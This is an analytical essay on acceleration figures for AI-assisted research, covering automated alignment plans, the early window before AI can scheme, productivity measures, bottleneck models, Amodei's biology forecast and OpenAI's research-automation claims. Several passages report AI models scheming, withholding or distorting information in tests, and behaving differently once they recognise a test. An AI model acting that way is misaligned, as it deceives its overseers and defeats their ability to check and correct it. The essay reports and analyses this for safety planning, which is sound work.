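# Numerical targets and forecasts for AI-accelerated research in developer plans and safety essays

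## What an acceleration figure measures and why safety plans need one

AI developers and writers on AI safety often give figures for how much AI will speed up research. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has forecast a century of progress in biology in five to ten years. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a supplement to the scenario AI 2027, estimates that an AI able to do the whole job of the best human AI researcher would make AI software improve 25 times faster than humans alone could. One way to compare such claims is by their compression, which is the number of years the progress would take at some baseline rate divided by the number of calendar years it takes with AI. A decade of progress in one year is a compression of 10.

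Many of these numbers are predictions about medicine or the economy, and it matters little if they are somewhat wrong. But some plans for making advanced AI safe work only if the number is large enough.

### A plan with a deadline

Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) examines a leading proposal for doing this research, which is to let AI agents take over a growing share of it as they improve. Developers would first build agents that can run alignment experiments, then use them to assemble the safety evidence for each next generation. They would hand over the main responsibility once agents beat humans at every relevant task. Anthropic expects that if it comes to rely heavily on automated alignment research, the first models able to automate much of AI research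 will also carry out the first autonomous alignment projects on which anything important depends.

The case for handing safety research to AI systems is largely about speed. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, argues that making a superintelligent AI safe may take a lot of difficult work, possibly in very little time, and that human researchers are slow and scarce. The same AI systems will also accelerate the research that makes AI more capable, so safety research will fall behind if it stays at a human pace.

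The plan could fail if the AI is scheming, meaning that it pretends to share its developers' goals while covertly pursuing others. According to *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*, to scheme, a model must be able to pursue a goal coherently, be aware that its developers did not intend that goal and are watching, and infer that it should therefore undermine them. A scheming AI assigned to alignment research could sabotage the work or withhold results it knows how to produce.

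So the plan depends on an early window, a period when AI is useful enough to speed up safety research but not yet capable enough to scheme successfully. Carlsmith, in *AI for AI safety*, calls nearly the same thing a "sweet spot" and sets two conditions for it. The best AIs must be able to improve safety radically, and they must be unable to disempower humanity given the precautions people have taken. The second condition is about what an AI could do, whatever it may want, so better security and monitoring can extend the window even with an AI that would scheme if it had the chance.

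Nobody can look up when the window closes. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes tests in which o3 deliberately withheld or distorted relevant information at a rate of 13%, which special training cut to 0.4%. A model that had learned to hide its behaviour better would produce the same drop, and models often recognise that they are being tested. Those models are old now, but the ambiguity applies to any model.

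The length of the window and the amount of work left together fix the speed that the plan demands:

**required average speed-up = years of work remaining ÷ length of the window in years**

If ten years of alignment work remain at the baseline pace and the window lasts six months, the work has to go 20 times faster (10 ÷ 0.5). If the window lasts a year, 10 times faster is enough.

The formula gives an average speed-up, and the peak has to be higher. If the speed-up climbs steadily from 1x on the day the window opens, it must reach 39x by the end to average 20x. The window also gets shorter as AI gets better at AI research. Suppose the window would last one year if capabilities advanced at their human-only pace. If AI doubles that pace, the window closes after six months, and the speed-up required for ten years of work rises from 10x to 20x. In this example, alignment research must accelerate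 ten times as much as capabilities do. Carlsmith describes two feedback loops, one in which AI improves AI and one in which AI improves safety, and argues that safety can stay ahead either by outpacing the capabilities loop or by restraining it. In the formula, restraint lengthens the window.

The least certain input is the number of years of work remaining. "Ten years" is a judgement about a problem that no one has solved. Carlsmith allows that the problem might be easy enough to solve with a little human effort, or so hard that no amount of research at the level of top human experts would solve it, in which case speeding up that research would not help.

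### Four speeds that are easy to confuse

A claim such as "AI makes research four times faster" can refer to at least four different quantities, and their values can differ widely at the same company in the same month.

Labour uplift is how many times faster researchers work with AI, leaving aside other limits on progress. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, defines it as the speedup that a company would value as much as its staff's AI assistance, if the speedup applied to everything they do, including meetings and thinking as well as coding. The term is also used for looser measures. One is how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI, which overstates the uplift because people with AI take on low-value tasks they would otherwise have skipped. Another is the share of code that AI writes, which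 is hard to convert into a speedup.

A count of code shows how large the gap can be. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), in a note for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps with nothing else. On those assumptions eight times the code makes a researcher about 2.8 times as productive. Kwa's own central estimate is lower, around 2.5x, because AI may write wordier code, or code of little use. (Others at METR disagree with the modelling.)

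AI 2027 uses the progress multiplier, which is how many times faster AI software improves with AI help than with humans alone, with computing power held fixed. By Kokotajlo and Lifland's definition, the multiplier is 5 if one week of work with AI improves algorithms as much as five weeks without any post-2024 AI. It is normally smaller than the labour uplift because researchers also need computing power for their experiments, and AI help doesn't give them more of it.

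Overall capabilities progress is the rate at which models improve from better software and more computing power together. Forecasters often express it in effective compute, which is training computing power multiplied by the efficiency gains from better software. AI assistance mostly speeds up the software part, at least at first, while data centres keep growing at their own pace. In an example from Redwood Research, a labour uplift of 4x makes AI research and development go about 2.15 times faster. If two-thirds of AI progress comes from algorithms and one-third from larger training runs, overall progress goes 2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3, or about 1.75 times faster. The split is a guess, and *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* gives software only two-fifths of progress, which would make overall progress less than 1.5 times faster.

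The fourth quantity, the speed-up of alignment research, is the one the safety plan needs, and it has the least data behind it. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) point out that nobody knows whether AI raises productivity as much for safety teams as for other teams. They suspect that safety is harder to accelerate because it is harder to measure. Capabilities researchers can often check whether a score went up, but researchers trying to make a model honest may miss its misbehaviour because the model hides it.

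Carlsmith divides alignment research into empirical work, which uses experiments and predictions like ordinary science, and conceptual work, which people can test only by thinking hard about whether an argument is right. Empirical work should be easier to automate safely. Conceptual work requires waiting for fewer experiments, so in principle AI could produce it fastest, but people are also worst at judging its quality.

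*Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that even AI agents that are not scheming will leave systematic errors in research that is hard to supervise, and that humans will probably find these errors harder to spot than human ones. Agents with shared weights and training data also tend to make the same mistakes, so agreement among them is weak confirmation. The numerator of the formula, years of work done, includes only work that holds up, so twenty times as many papers is not the same as a 20x speed-up.

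### Many copies and faster thought

AI can add research labour because each system can think faster than a person and a developer can run many copies at once. Headline figures often multiply speed by the number of copies, as though a thousand researchers working for a year were the same as one researcher working for a thousand years.

*Some thoughts on automating alignment research* gives separate figures for the speed of AI researchers and their number. The essay imagines a cautious group of developers that leads its competitors, stops capabilities work just before it becomes dangerous, and spends the lead on alignment. It assumes that an AI needs 100 tokens (the fragments of text that a language model produces one by one) to match one second of a human researcher's work, and that it produces them in ten parallel streams of ten tokens. At 50 tokens per second in each stream, the AI thinks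 five times as fast as the human. It also works 24 hours a day instead of eight, which raises the figure to 15x. Each month of lead then gives 15 months of research by each of 15,000 simulated researchers. The essay's inputs actually give about 40,000 researchers, because the calculation includes the longer working day in the speed but not in the head count. The 100-token figure is a weaker point, since the author admits to having more or less made it up.

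At 15x speed alone, ten years of research would use up eight months of lead. The thousands of copies could shorten that further, depending on how well the work can be divided among them. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) starts from the fact that an idea can be reused without being produced again. Two robot factories make twice as many robots as one, but two research teams that write the same paper have produced only one paper's worth of ideas. Extra researchers help only if they do different work and can combine the results.

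Some steps also have to happen in sequence. Trammell gives the example of doubling a robot factory's productivity. No number of extra engineers could do this in ten minutes, because someone has to find improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds. A training run is also sequential. Each computation depends on earlier ones, so more chips allow more runs at once but don't make any single run much shorter. Faster thinking shortens the human work between steps, which is why Redwood Research rates a given factor of extra speed as much more useful than the same factor of extra staff.

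Faster workers are more useful than additional ones, but how much more is guesswork. In the discussion of *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, one calculation applies a rather strong penalty for adding workers by raising their number to the power 0.4, so that 50 times as many workers equal a workforce about 5 times as fast. The essay imagines an AI company with 200,000 copies of the best human researcher, each running 50 times faster than a person, which multiplies out to the labour of ten million people. The essay's best guess is that progress would go around 20 times faster.

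AI copies have an advantage over groups of human researchers because they start with identical knowledge and can share code and experiment logs without years of training. Trammell expects this to bring a large one-time gain in how many can usefully work together. But sameness can also slow research. Trammell remarks that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

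### Bottlenecks

Two simple models show how a very large speed-up in one part of research shrinks by the time it reaches the whole. Amdahl's law comes from computer engineering, where it describes how much a program gains when only part of it runs faster. If AI speeds up a share *p* of the work by a factor *s* and the rest takes as long as before, then

**total speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p* ÷ *s*)**

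If AI instantly completes 90% of the work in a ten-month project, one month of work remains and the project finishes ten times faster. This is the largest speedup possible without also speeding up the remaining 10%. If AI does the 90% only ten times faster, the project takes 1.9 months, a speedup of about 5.3x.

This rule is demanding for the safety plan, because a 20x speed-up allows at most 5% of the original work to stay at human speed, even if everything else takes no time. Human checking of AI research could easily fill that 5%. *Some thoughts on automating alignment research* says that if the methods need human supervisors, the supervisors' speed and number may limit the research. Kokotajlo and Lifland apply similar reasoning to AI research itself. They suppose that AI makes coding about 100 times faster but expect a much smaller speed-up for research as a whole, because people must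 still wait for experiments to run, discuss the results and decide what to try next.

Amdahl's law is too strict in assuming that the remaining work is fixed. Researchers can change how they work when one part of it gets much faster, for instance by writing more careful code so that they need fewer experiments. Kwa's note gives some evidence that they do. If the non-coding half of a researcher's job were a rigid bottleneck, and researchers divided their time sensibly, code output could at most double, however fast AI wrote the code. Anthropic reported an eightfold rise, and although part of that may be padding, it is hard to reconcile with a twofold limit.

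Economists have a standard formula for inputs that can partly stand in for each other, the Cobb-Douglas production function. With labour and experiment compute (the computing power that researchers use to test ideas) as the two inputs, and equal weights, it reads

**speed-up of progress = (labour multiplier)^0.5 × (compute multiplier)^0.5**

Ten times the labour with the same compute gives the square root of 10, about 3.2x. Ten times both gives 10x. Adding labour alone has no ceiling, but each further gain takes more of it, and reaching 10x this way takes 100 times the original labour. In this formula, "ten times the labour" means researchers who work ten times as fast. Ten times as many researchers would bring less, for the reasons Trammell gives.

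Equal weights are a convenient starting point, and *A breakdown of AI capability levels* also offers the square root as a reasonable first guess. AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* expected experiment compute to hold progress back even with abundant AI labour, but also thought AI could extract many more insights from the same chips. Redwood Research prefers a weight of 0.55 on labour and finds anything from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. With ten times the labour, a weight of 0.3 gives a 2x speedup and a weight of 0.7 gives 5x.

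Under the formula, the 20x speed-up in the example requires a labour uplift of 400x if compute is fixed and labour and compute have equal weights. A labour weight of 0.7 lowers the required uplift to about 70x, and a weight of 0.3 raises it above 20,000x. These figures take the model beyond its reliable range, since Redwood Research trusts it only for increases below about 30x, and the weights describe AI research in general rather than alignment research. They do suggest that the safety plan depends on compute as well as capable AI. If a developer gave its alignment researchers four times as much experiment compute by taking it from capabilities work, the required labour uplift would fall from 400x to 100x.

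The formula also describes the rate of progress at one moment. If the easy discoveries come first, maintaining a given rate takes more and more effort, and a 3.2x speed-up on the first day of a year yields less than 3.2 years of progress by the end of the year.

### Questions to put to a figure

Acceleration figures can measure different things. A 10x labour uplift is compatible with 3.2x software progress, even less overall capabilities progress, and almost any speedup in alignment research. An author who infers one of these from another should explain how.

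An acceleration figure depends on its baseline. Kokotajlo and Lifland compare with a company that uses no AI from after 2024, while Anthropic's count of code uses 2021–2024 as its baseline. If AI already makes a laboratory 1.5 times as fast as humans alone, a future speedup of 15x over humans alone is only 10x over the present pace. Phrases such as "a decade of research" are even more ambiguous, because in a field that has been accelerating, ten years at the average pace of the past decade contain less progress than ten years at today's pace.

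The evidence for an acceleration figure is often a staff survey, and people judge their own speed badly. Kwa recalls a METR trial of early-2025 AI tools in which experienced open-source developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Today's tools are far better, but the trial is still a reason to doubt self-assessments. METR (2026) judged a staff survey in one of Anthropic's risk reports to be weak evidence for the same reason, and also because of its sample size and the way it framed its questions. Chan and colleagues note that benchmarks, another source of evidence, mostly test software engineering and leave out the choice of what to investigate. Many of the largest figures come from informed intuition, without support from surveys or benchmarks.

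The date of the speed-up matters because it helps the safety plan only if it arrives inside the early window. Larger speed-ups tend to arrive later, since very large ones require very capable AI, which is the AI most likely to be able to scheme successfully. *Some thoughts on automating alignment research* puts superintelligence only years or months away once AI can speed up alignment research more than threefold.

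The meaning of an acceleration figure also depends on whether its author offers it as a target, a forecast, a hope or a warning threshold. A company that announces a target promises to work towards it but may miss it. A forecast is what its author expects to happen, whether or not they welcome it, and later events can prove it wrong. A hope describes what AI might do if things go well, with no probability attached, and readers tend to remember it as a forecast. Anthropic uses a doubling of the pace of AI progress as a warning threshold, a level at which the risks from automated research call for a closer look. A threshold like this is not a forecast. A doubling of the pace of alignment research, by contrast, would be good news, though still far short of the 20x in the example.

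## Amodei's forecast of a century of biology in five to ten years

Dario Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) describes what AI could do for the world if its development goes well. He predicts that AI will let biology and medicine make, in five to ten years, the progress that human biologists would otherwise have made in the next 50 to 100. He calls this the "compressed 21st century". Nobody will be able to observe how much progress humans would have made without AI, so people could still disagree in 2040 about whether he was right.

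### From a country of geniuses to ten times the discoveries

The five to ten years begin when what Amodei calls powerful AI, or a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", arrives. He means a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can do anything a person can do through a computer, and works alone on tasks for days or weeks. It has no body, but it can operate laboratory equipment or tell people which experiments to run. The computers that trained it can run millions of copies, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.

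Amodei doesn't think such a country would transform the world within days, because hardware takes time to build and experiments take time to run. He also rejects the opposite view, that missing data and social obstacles limit progress so much that more intelligence would add very little. He says the economist Tyler Cowen and the writer Matt Yglesias have raised this worry, though he doubts that they fully hold it. He replies that he can think of hundreds of problems that a large group of very smart people would solve much faster, especially if they could act in the world as well as analyse it.

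Amodei borrows an idea from economics to find a position in between. The marginal return to an input is what one more unit of it adds, and this depends on the other inputs. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots. He proposes asking about the marginal returns to intelligence, meaning how much being smarter helps with a task and how soon something else runs short.

Amodei names five factors that can slow AI-accelerated research. Cells and animals grow at their own speed, and experiments often have to follow one another. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where theorists have too few measurements to choose between their ideas. Some systems are too chaotic to predict far ahead. Human institutions, such as the rules for clinical trials, change slowly. Physical laws are fixed. Most of the other limits should loosen with time as a clever enough AI finds ways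 around them, for instance by developing a cell test that replaces an experiment on live animals.

Amodei expects high returns to intelligence in biology, despite its slow experiments, poor data and great complexity, because he has in mind an AI that does a biologist's whole job, including designing experiments and inventing methods. He estimates that a very small number of discoveries, about one a year, arguably drive more than half of the field's progress. Most are tools for measuring or altering living things, such as CRISPR gene editing, genome sequencing and mRNA vaccines. He thinks the rate of these discoveries could rise tenfold or more with many more talented researchers.

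Amodei draws his reasons from the history of biological discoveries. The same few people often make these discoveries repeatedly, which suggests skill rather than random search. Many discoveries could also have come years earlier. For example, biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realize that it could be used for general gene editing. Successful projects are often scrappy ones that few people thought promising, so lack of money doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle. Many of the discoveries, perhaps most, are also independent, so researchers could pursue them at the same time.

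Amodei calls the tenfold figure a guess and supports it with these examples and his experience as a biologist, not with a fitted model or data set. The examples are all successes seen in hindsight, which makes them look more overdue than they may have been. Genome sequencing, which is also on his list of major discoveries, became far cheaper in the later part of CRISPR's 25-year delay. If biologists needed plentiful sequence data to see what CRISPR was for, one discovery depended on another, and cleverness alone would not have eliminated the delay.

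### What the range implies

"50 to 100 years in five to ten" could mean a speedup of anywhere from 5 times (50 years of progress in ten) to 20 times (100 years in five). Pairing the two low ends or the two high ends gives 10 times, which matches the tenfold rate of discovery and is presumably what Amodei means.

Ten times as many major discoveries need not bring ten times the progress. Suppose that major discoveries account for half of progress and that the other half continues at its old rate. Then

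**speed-up of progress = 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5**

If major discoveries account for 80% of progress and come ten times faster, while the rest continues at its current pace, overall progress is 8.2 times faster. Amodei reaches 10 by adding that everything else in biology and medicine mostly follows from the major discoveries. That is plausible over decades but more doubtful over five years, because turning a new tool into a treatment takes trials, factories and trained doctors.

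Amodei's forecast allows for slow laboratories, though he doesn't calculate their effect. A million copies of an AI model working on biology at ten times human speed would do the work of ten million people. That is about twenty times the number of life scientists in the United States, which is a little over 500,000 according to Niko McCarty's *Levers for Biological Progress*, a reply to Amodei's essay. Amodei estimates that a workforce of this size, with every member smarter than a Nobel laureate, would make discoveries only about ten times as fast.

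His predictions for particular diseases are even looser, and he says he used no rigorous methodology for them. Cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year, so Amodei concludes that human science is on track to eliminate most cancer this century. At that pace, death rates would fall by 64% in 50 years and 87% in 100. He thinks the compressed century could bring a reduction of 95% or more, which would take almost 150 years at the current pace. He also predicts a doubling of the human lifespan, but concedes that nobody may be able to confirm it within the five to ten years.

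### A thousand years in ten, but not a hundred in one

Amodei is open to the idea that AI could deliver 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years, though he grants that this may sound absurd. He is very sceptical that it could deliver 100 years of progress in one, although that is the same 100x speedup as 1,000 years in ten.

Amodei explains that experiments and new hardware involve an unavoidable delay. Each takes a certain time, and researchers must repeat the cycle some minimum number of times to learn what they can't work out by reasoning. But many cycles can run in parallel. If a new kind of drug needs three year-long rounds of trials, no amount of intelligence will finish it in one year, but a thousand such drugs could all be finished in three. If all progress worked this way, a century of it and a millennium of it would both take three years, and his asymmetry would make sense.

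Doubting that a century of progress could fit into one year, while allowing that a millennium could fit into ten, makes less sense if later discoveries build on earlier ones. The pace then depends on the longest chain of steps that have to happen in order. If that chain is ten times as long for a millennium as for a century, and the century takes more than one year, the millennium must take more than ten. In a middle case, the chain might grow with the square root of the progress, so that a millennium takes about 3.2 times as long as a century. A millennium would then fit into ten years only if a century fitted into about three, which is faster than Amodei's main forecast.

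Amodei could answer that AI will gradually shorten the delays by building cell models or simulations that replace slower experiments. The first year would then be the slowest, which is another reason to doubt a century of progress in one year. It is unclear how much faster the later years would be. Molecular biology is only about 80 years old, by McCarty's count, so a thousand years of progress is more than twelve times the field's history. The limits Amodei describes are good grounds for doubting 100 years in one, but they give much less support to 1,000 years in ten, which also requires that most of the discoveries don't depend on one another.

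### Objections from the laboratory

McCarty shares Amodei's hopes and accepts his list of obstacles, but thinks Amodei mostly leaves out the tools biologists would need to overcome them. Many of biology's bottlenecks are physical. Copying a piece of DNA and inserting it into cells, a step in nearly every molecular biology experiment, takes up to a week. Human cells divide about once a day. The price of making DNA fell 200-fold in 25 years but has been flat or rising since 2020.

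Data is the deeper problem, because biologists can't predict the results of even simple experiments. For example, they can't tell whether the bacterium *E. coli* will make a working protein from a plant gene until they try it. When scientists deleted the important gene Akt1 in mice, about 40% died as newborns and the rest appeared entirely normal. McCarty doubts that even a superintelligent AI could work at its full potential with data this poor. He also quotes the biologist Sam Rodriques, whose laboratory spent six months finding out that a project was failing because a chemical had leached out of a rubber gasket. To find the cause, a robot would have had to notice an oily film on a dish.

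Amodei anticipates much of this. The AI he describes would invent better measuring tools, which he counts among the major discoveries it would make ten times as often. But McCarty wants faster experiments and better data first, so that researchers can build more powerful AI for biology, while Amodei expects powerful AI to come first and produce the faster experiments. If McCarty is right about the order, researchers may spend several of the five to ten years on equipment and data before progress speeds up much.

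Amodei treats AlphaFold, the Nobel Prize-winning system that predicts the shapes of proteins, as proof of principle that AI can solve problems on which humans had spent decades. *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast*, by an academic who works on medical data, counters that AlphaFold has yet to revolutionize drug development. The second point is more relevant to a forecast about cures, but it is weaker evidence against a forecast for an AI that could run the whole research process, since AlphaFold does only one step of it.

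Clinical trials are the most familiar objection, and Amodei has a fairly good answer. Trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so detecting the benefit takes huge studies. Drugs that work very well go faster, as when regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months. He allows about a year per drug from start to finish, which leaves time for several attempts within the decade. But that assumes regulators can handle many drugs at once. In Dwarkesh Patel's early 2026 interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei worried that AI would discover drugs so quickly that the approval process could not keep up. He also distinguished inventing a cure from getting it to everyone, and pointed out that polio survives in remote places decades after the vaccine was invented.

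A remark in the same interview weakens the forecast more. Amodei was nearly certain that AI would master tasks whose results a computer can check, such as coding, but he had a little doubt about tasks that are hard to verify, such as making a fundamental discovery like CRISPR. The tenfold figure depends on discoveries of that kind.

### The moving start date

In 2024 Amodei thought powerful AI could come as early as 2026, though it might take much longer. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, he wrote that it could be as little as one to two years away, but again said it could be considerably further. He told Patel he was 90% confident that it would arrive within ten years and had a hunch, "more like a 50/50 thing", that it would take one to three years. He also recalled having predicted powerful AI for "2026, maybe 2027", which is firmer than what he had written.

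In September 2026 he published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which calls on AI companies to slow down. It repeats his belief that AI could cure most major diseases "in the next 5–10 years". The table lists these statements. The five to ten years start with the arrival of powerful AI in every row except the last, where Amodei counts from the present.

| Statement | Powerful AI arrives | Five to ten years later |
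|---|---|---|
| *Machines of Loving Grace*, October 2024 | 2026 at the earliest | 2031–2036 |
| *The Adolescence of Technology*, January 2026 | perhaps 2027–2028 | 2032–2038 |
| Interview with Patel, early 2026 | 2027–2029, at even odds | 2032–2039 |
| *We Must Pace the Frontier*, September 2026 | no date in this forecast | 2031–2036 |

Amodei's date for the cures is the same as it was in 2024, but the date by which he hopes powerful AI will arrive has slipped by a year or more. If it arrives in 2028, finishing between 2031 and 2036 would leave three to eight years for the work. Fitting a century of progress into that time would mean speeding up research by a factor of about 12 to 33, well above the original 10. Amodei may just be repeating a familiar phrase, and curing most major diseases may take less than a century's worth of progress. Still, he now seems to count the five to ten years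 from the time of writing rather than from the arrival of powerful AI.

His view of AI's own progress has changed more. In a 2024 footnote, Amodei expected AI to help build better AI, but less than readers might imagine, because intelligence has diminishing returns. In September 2026 he wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. This speedup doesn't refute the footnote, which was mostly about science outside AI. Faster AI progress would make the compressed century start sooner, but it wouldn't make cells divide faster once that century began.

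Amodei wants a slowdown that would add a year or two before models reach critical levels of capability. This would further delay the start of the five to ten years, and if powerful AI arrives a year or two later, the cures will too. He doesn't treat that delay as minor. His own father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

### Whether the tenfold figure carries over to alignment research

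Alignment researchers can copy a model exactly, change one thing and run it again the same afternoon, without having to grow cells or wait for patients. Amodei makes a similar point about neuroscience, where experiments on artificial networks are much easier than experiments on brains. If biology could go ten times faster despite slow laboratory work, alignment research might seem able to go faster still, at least until it runs short of computing power.

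Amodei's tenfold figure is based on the history of biology, which has produced about one major discovery a year, including many that seem to have come later than they could have. Alignment is a young field without a comparable record of breakthroughs, so nobody can make the same kind of estimate by asking how much sooner a cleverer researcher would have found them.

Checking results is also harder. A large enough trial will usually expose a drug that doesn't work, but an ineffective safety technique can pass its tests because the model detects that it is being tested. Amodei reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised some of Anthropic's alignment tests as tests. When researchers altered a test model's beliefs to make it think the situation was real, it behaved worse. In the terms of his 2024 essay, this is a shortage of data, like the lack of measurements in particle physics, and more intelligence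 may not help much until someone finds a better way to measure. Amodei acknowledges that researchers understand only "a tiny fraction" of what happens inside their models, as Olson (2026) notes in *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak*.

In his biology forecast, Amodei also assumes that the AI is aligned, which is what alignment research is trying to achieve. His virtual biologists try to cure diseases and stay within the law. He says that if the AI is unaligned, the discussion returns to risk. A scheming AI could still produce a useful drug, since a trial would show whether it worked, but its alignment research would be much harder to trust.

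Biology speeds up tenfold only after powerful AI arrives. Amodei writes that a country of geniuses would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world" if it chose to, so unless strong precautions held it back, the early window for alignment research would already have closed. Alignment research therefore needs its speed-up from weaker systems, which the biology argument doesn't cover. The year or two that Amodei asks for in *We Must Pace the Frontier* would help by lengthening the window. Adding two years to a one-year window would cut the speed-up required for ten years of work from 10x to about 3.3x.

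## OpenAI's statements about a decade of research in a year or a month

In June 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested in his essay *The Gentle Singularity* that if people can do "a decade's worth of research in a year, or a month", progress will plainly look very different. Eight months earlier, Amodei had written that he was very sceptical that AI could deliver a century of biology in one year. A decade of research in a month would be an even larger speed-up, though Altman was writing about a different field.

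Doing a decade of research in a year would be a 10-fold speedup, and doing it in a month would be 120-fold. Altman mentions both in one sentence, as a hope rather than a forecast, and gives no date or probability for either. He says only that progress would be faster if research sped up that much. A little later, he ends a sentence about robots that build more robots with the same words about faster progress.

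Altman probably means AI research, because the preceding sentences are about using AI to find better algorithms and new kinds of computing hardware. He also expects science in general to speed up, and speculates that by 2035 people might solve high-energy physics one year and begin colonising space the next. OpenAI has since made the benefits of scientific progress one of its three main goals, but neither its *Building standards for the next phase of AI* (September 2026) nor *An Alien Mind* (2026), by its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, attaches a number to that goal. Pachocki adds that the company could make its models better at mathematics research but gives priority to AI that improves AI and to automated alignment research.

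A decade of AI research is hard to use as a unit of progress because computing power grew enormously over the past decade. Pachocki regards new algorithms largely as discoveries that researchers made on the way to larger computers. If he is right, faster thinking alone would not reproduce ten years of progress. Under the equal-weights formula for labour and compute, a 10x speed-up with fixed compute requires 100 times the labour, and a 120x speed-up requires 14,400 times. The second figure is far outside the formula's reliable range, but it shows how much more labour would be needed for Altman's decade of research in a month than for his decade in a year.

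### Two or three times more productive

The only evidence Altman offers nearby is that scientists tell OpenAI they are "two or three times more productive" than before AI. He doesn't say who these scientists are, how many there are, what they study or how they worked out that figure. Scientists who tell an AI company about their productivity are likely to be among its keenest users.

Developers in METR's trial thought they were faster when they were actually slower, which is a reason to check such self-assessments against finished work. But the trial covered experienced programmers working on software they knew well, so it doesn't show that the scientists Altman cites were mistaken.

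Even if the scientists are exactly right, they are describing labour uplift. If labour and compute are weighted equally and compute is fixed, an uplift of two or three makes progress about 1.4 to 1.7 times faster. A single report also does not show how fast the figure is rising. Going from 3x to 10x requires better AI, more compute or both, and Altman does not estimate how much of either would be needed.

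### From research intern to automated researcher

OpenAI announced more definite goals in a livestream on 28 October 2025. Harvey (2025) reported in *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI's Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028* that the company was aiming for an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028, which would handle whole research projects on its own. The Information attributed the dates to Pachocki as a "very specific prediction" and gave March 2028 as the date for the second system. Neither goal specifies how much research would speed up, and an intern-level assistant might make its users 10% faster or twice as fast.

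On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached the first goal "according to our measurements". *Research acceleration* (2026) defines a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI assessed this itself. The post describes how researchers use coding agents (AI systems that write and run code over many steps) but names no test that the system had to pass.

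By mid-August the median researcher, ranked by agent use, was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. The research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Before June, agents had run for less total time than people worked.

Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, described this as more than three days of research output for each day that humans work. But OpenAI counted how long the agents ran, not what they achieved. It counted eight hours as a workday, so 3.1 workdays is about 25 hours, which one agent per researcher would almost reach by running day and night. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* makes the same distinction between OpenAI handing work to agents and agents replacing researchers.

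If an hour of agent time were worth an hour of a researcher's time, OpenAI would have 4.1 times its human labour, and the equal-weights formula would give progress about twice as fast. An agent-hour could be worth much less, because some of the work fails or needs redoing, or more, because agents write code faster than people do.

OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at tasks researchers gave them, where the outcome was clear enough to check. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. That fits OpenAI's definition, because an intern works under direction, but the definition also includes tasks several times as long. The figures make it plausible that agents can do some of those tasks, but they are weaker evidence of how reliably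 agents do them, which matters more for the pace of research.

Experiments per active experimenter reached their highest level since OpenAI began tracking them in January 2025. Greater use of agents was associated with more experiments, but OpenAI's computing power had also grown, and the post doesn't separate the two effects. People still decided what to work on, and high-level planning made up a tiny share of what agents wrote. OpenAI expects overall progress to speed up less than these measures because work that agents can't do becomes the bottleneck. It believes agents are "meaningfully accelerating" research but gives no multiple for the overall speedup.

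*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) uses a more direct measure of progress, perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI's log-perplexity on one dataset was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and has since fallen below 0.8, with the decline accelerating steeply in 2026. Pachocki thinks an "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, could come as soon as 2027. Faster improvement in a model is better evidence of faster research than heavy use of agents, although larger computers could also have produced some of that improvement.

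OpenAI still gives March 2028 as the date for its automated AI researcher and reports strong progress. If Altman's year of tenfold research progress began when that system arrived, it would end in March 2029. OpenAI has not linked that year to the system's arrival, and an automated researcher that still has to wait for compute and human approval might speed up research by much less than ten times.

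### The fivefold threshold

Two months before Altman's essay, OpenAI named a speed of AI progress that it would consider dangerous. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is OpenAI's policy for capabilities that could cause severe harm, which the company defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Under this policy, OpenAI tracks capabilities related to biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement, with a High and a Critical threshold for each.

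A model reaches the High level for self-improvement if its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. OpenAI must then protect the model with stronger security. The research intern sounds fairly close to this level, though a mid-career engineer is more experienced than an intern.

Critical means that a model can improve itself recursively, with AI research and development fully automated. Either of two indicators is enough:

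- The leading indicator is a superhuman research-scientist agent.
- The lagging indicator is a generational improvement in models, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to its o3, in one-fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. OpenAI must be able to sustain this pace for several months.

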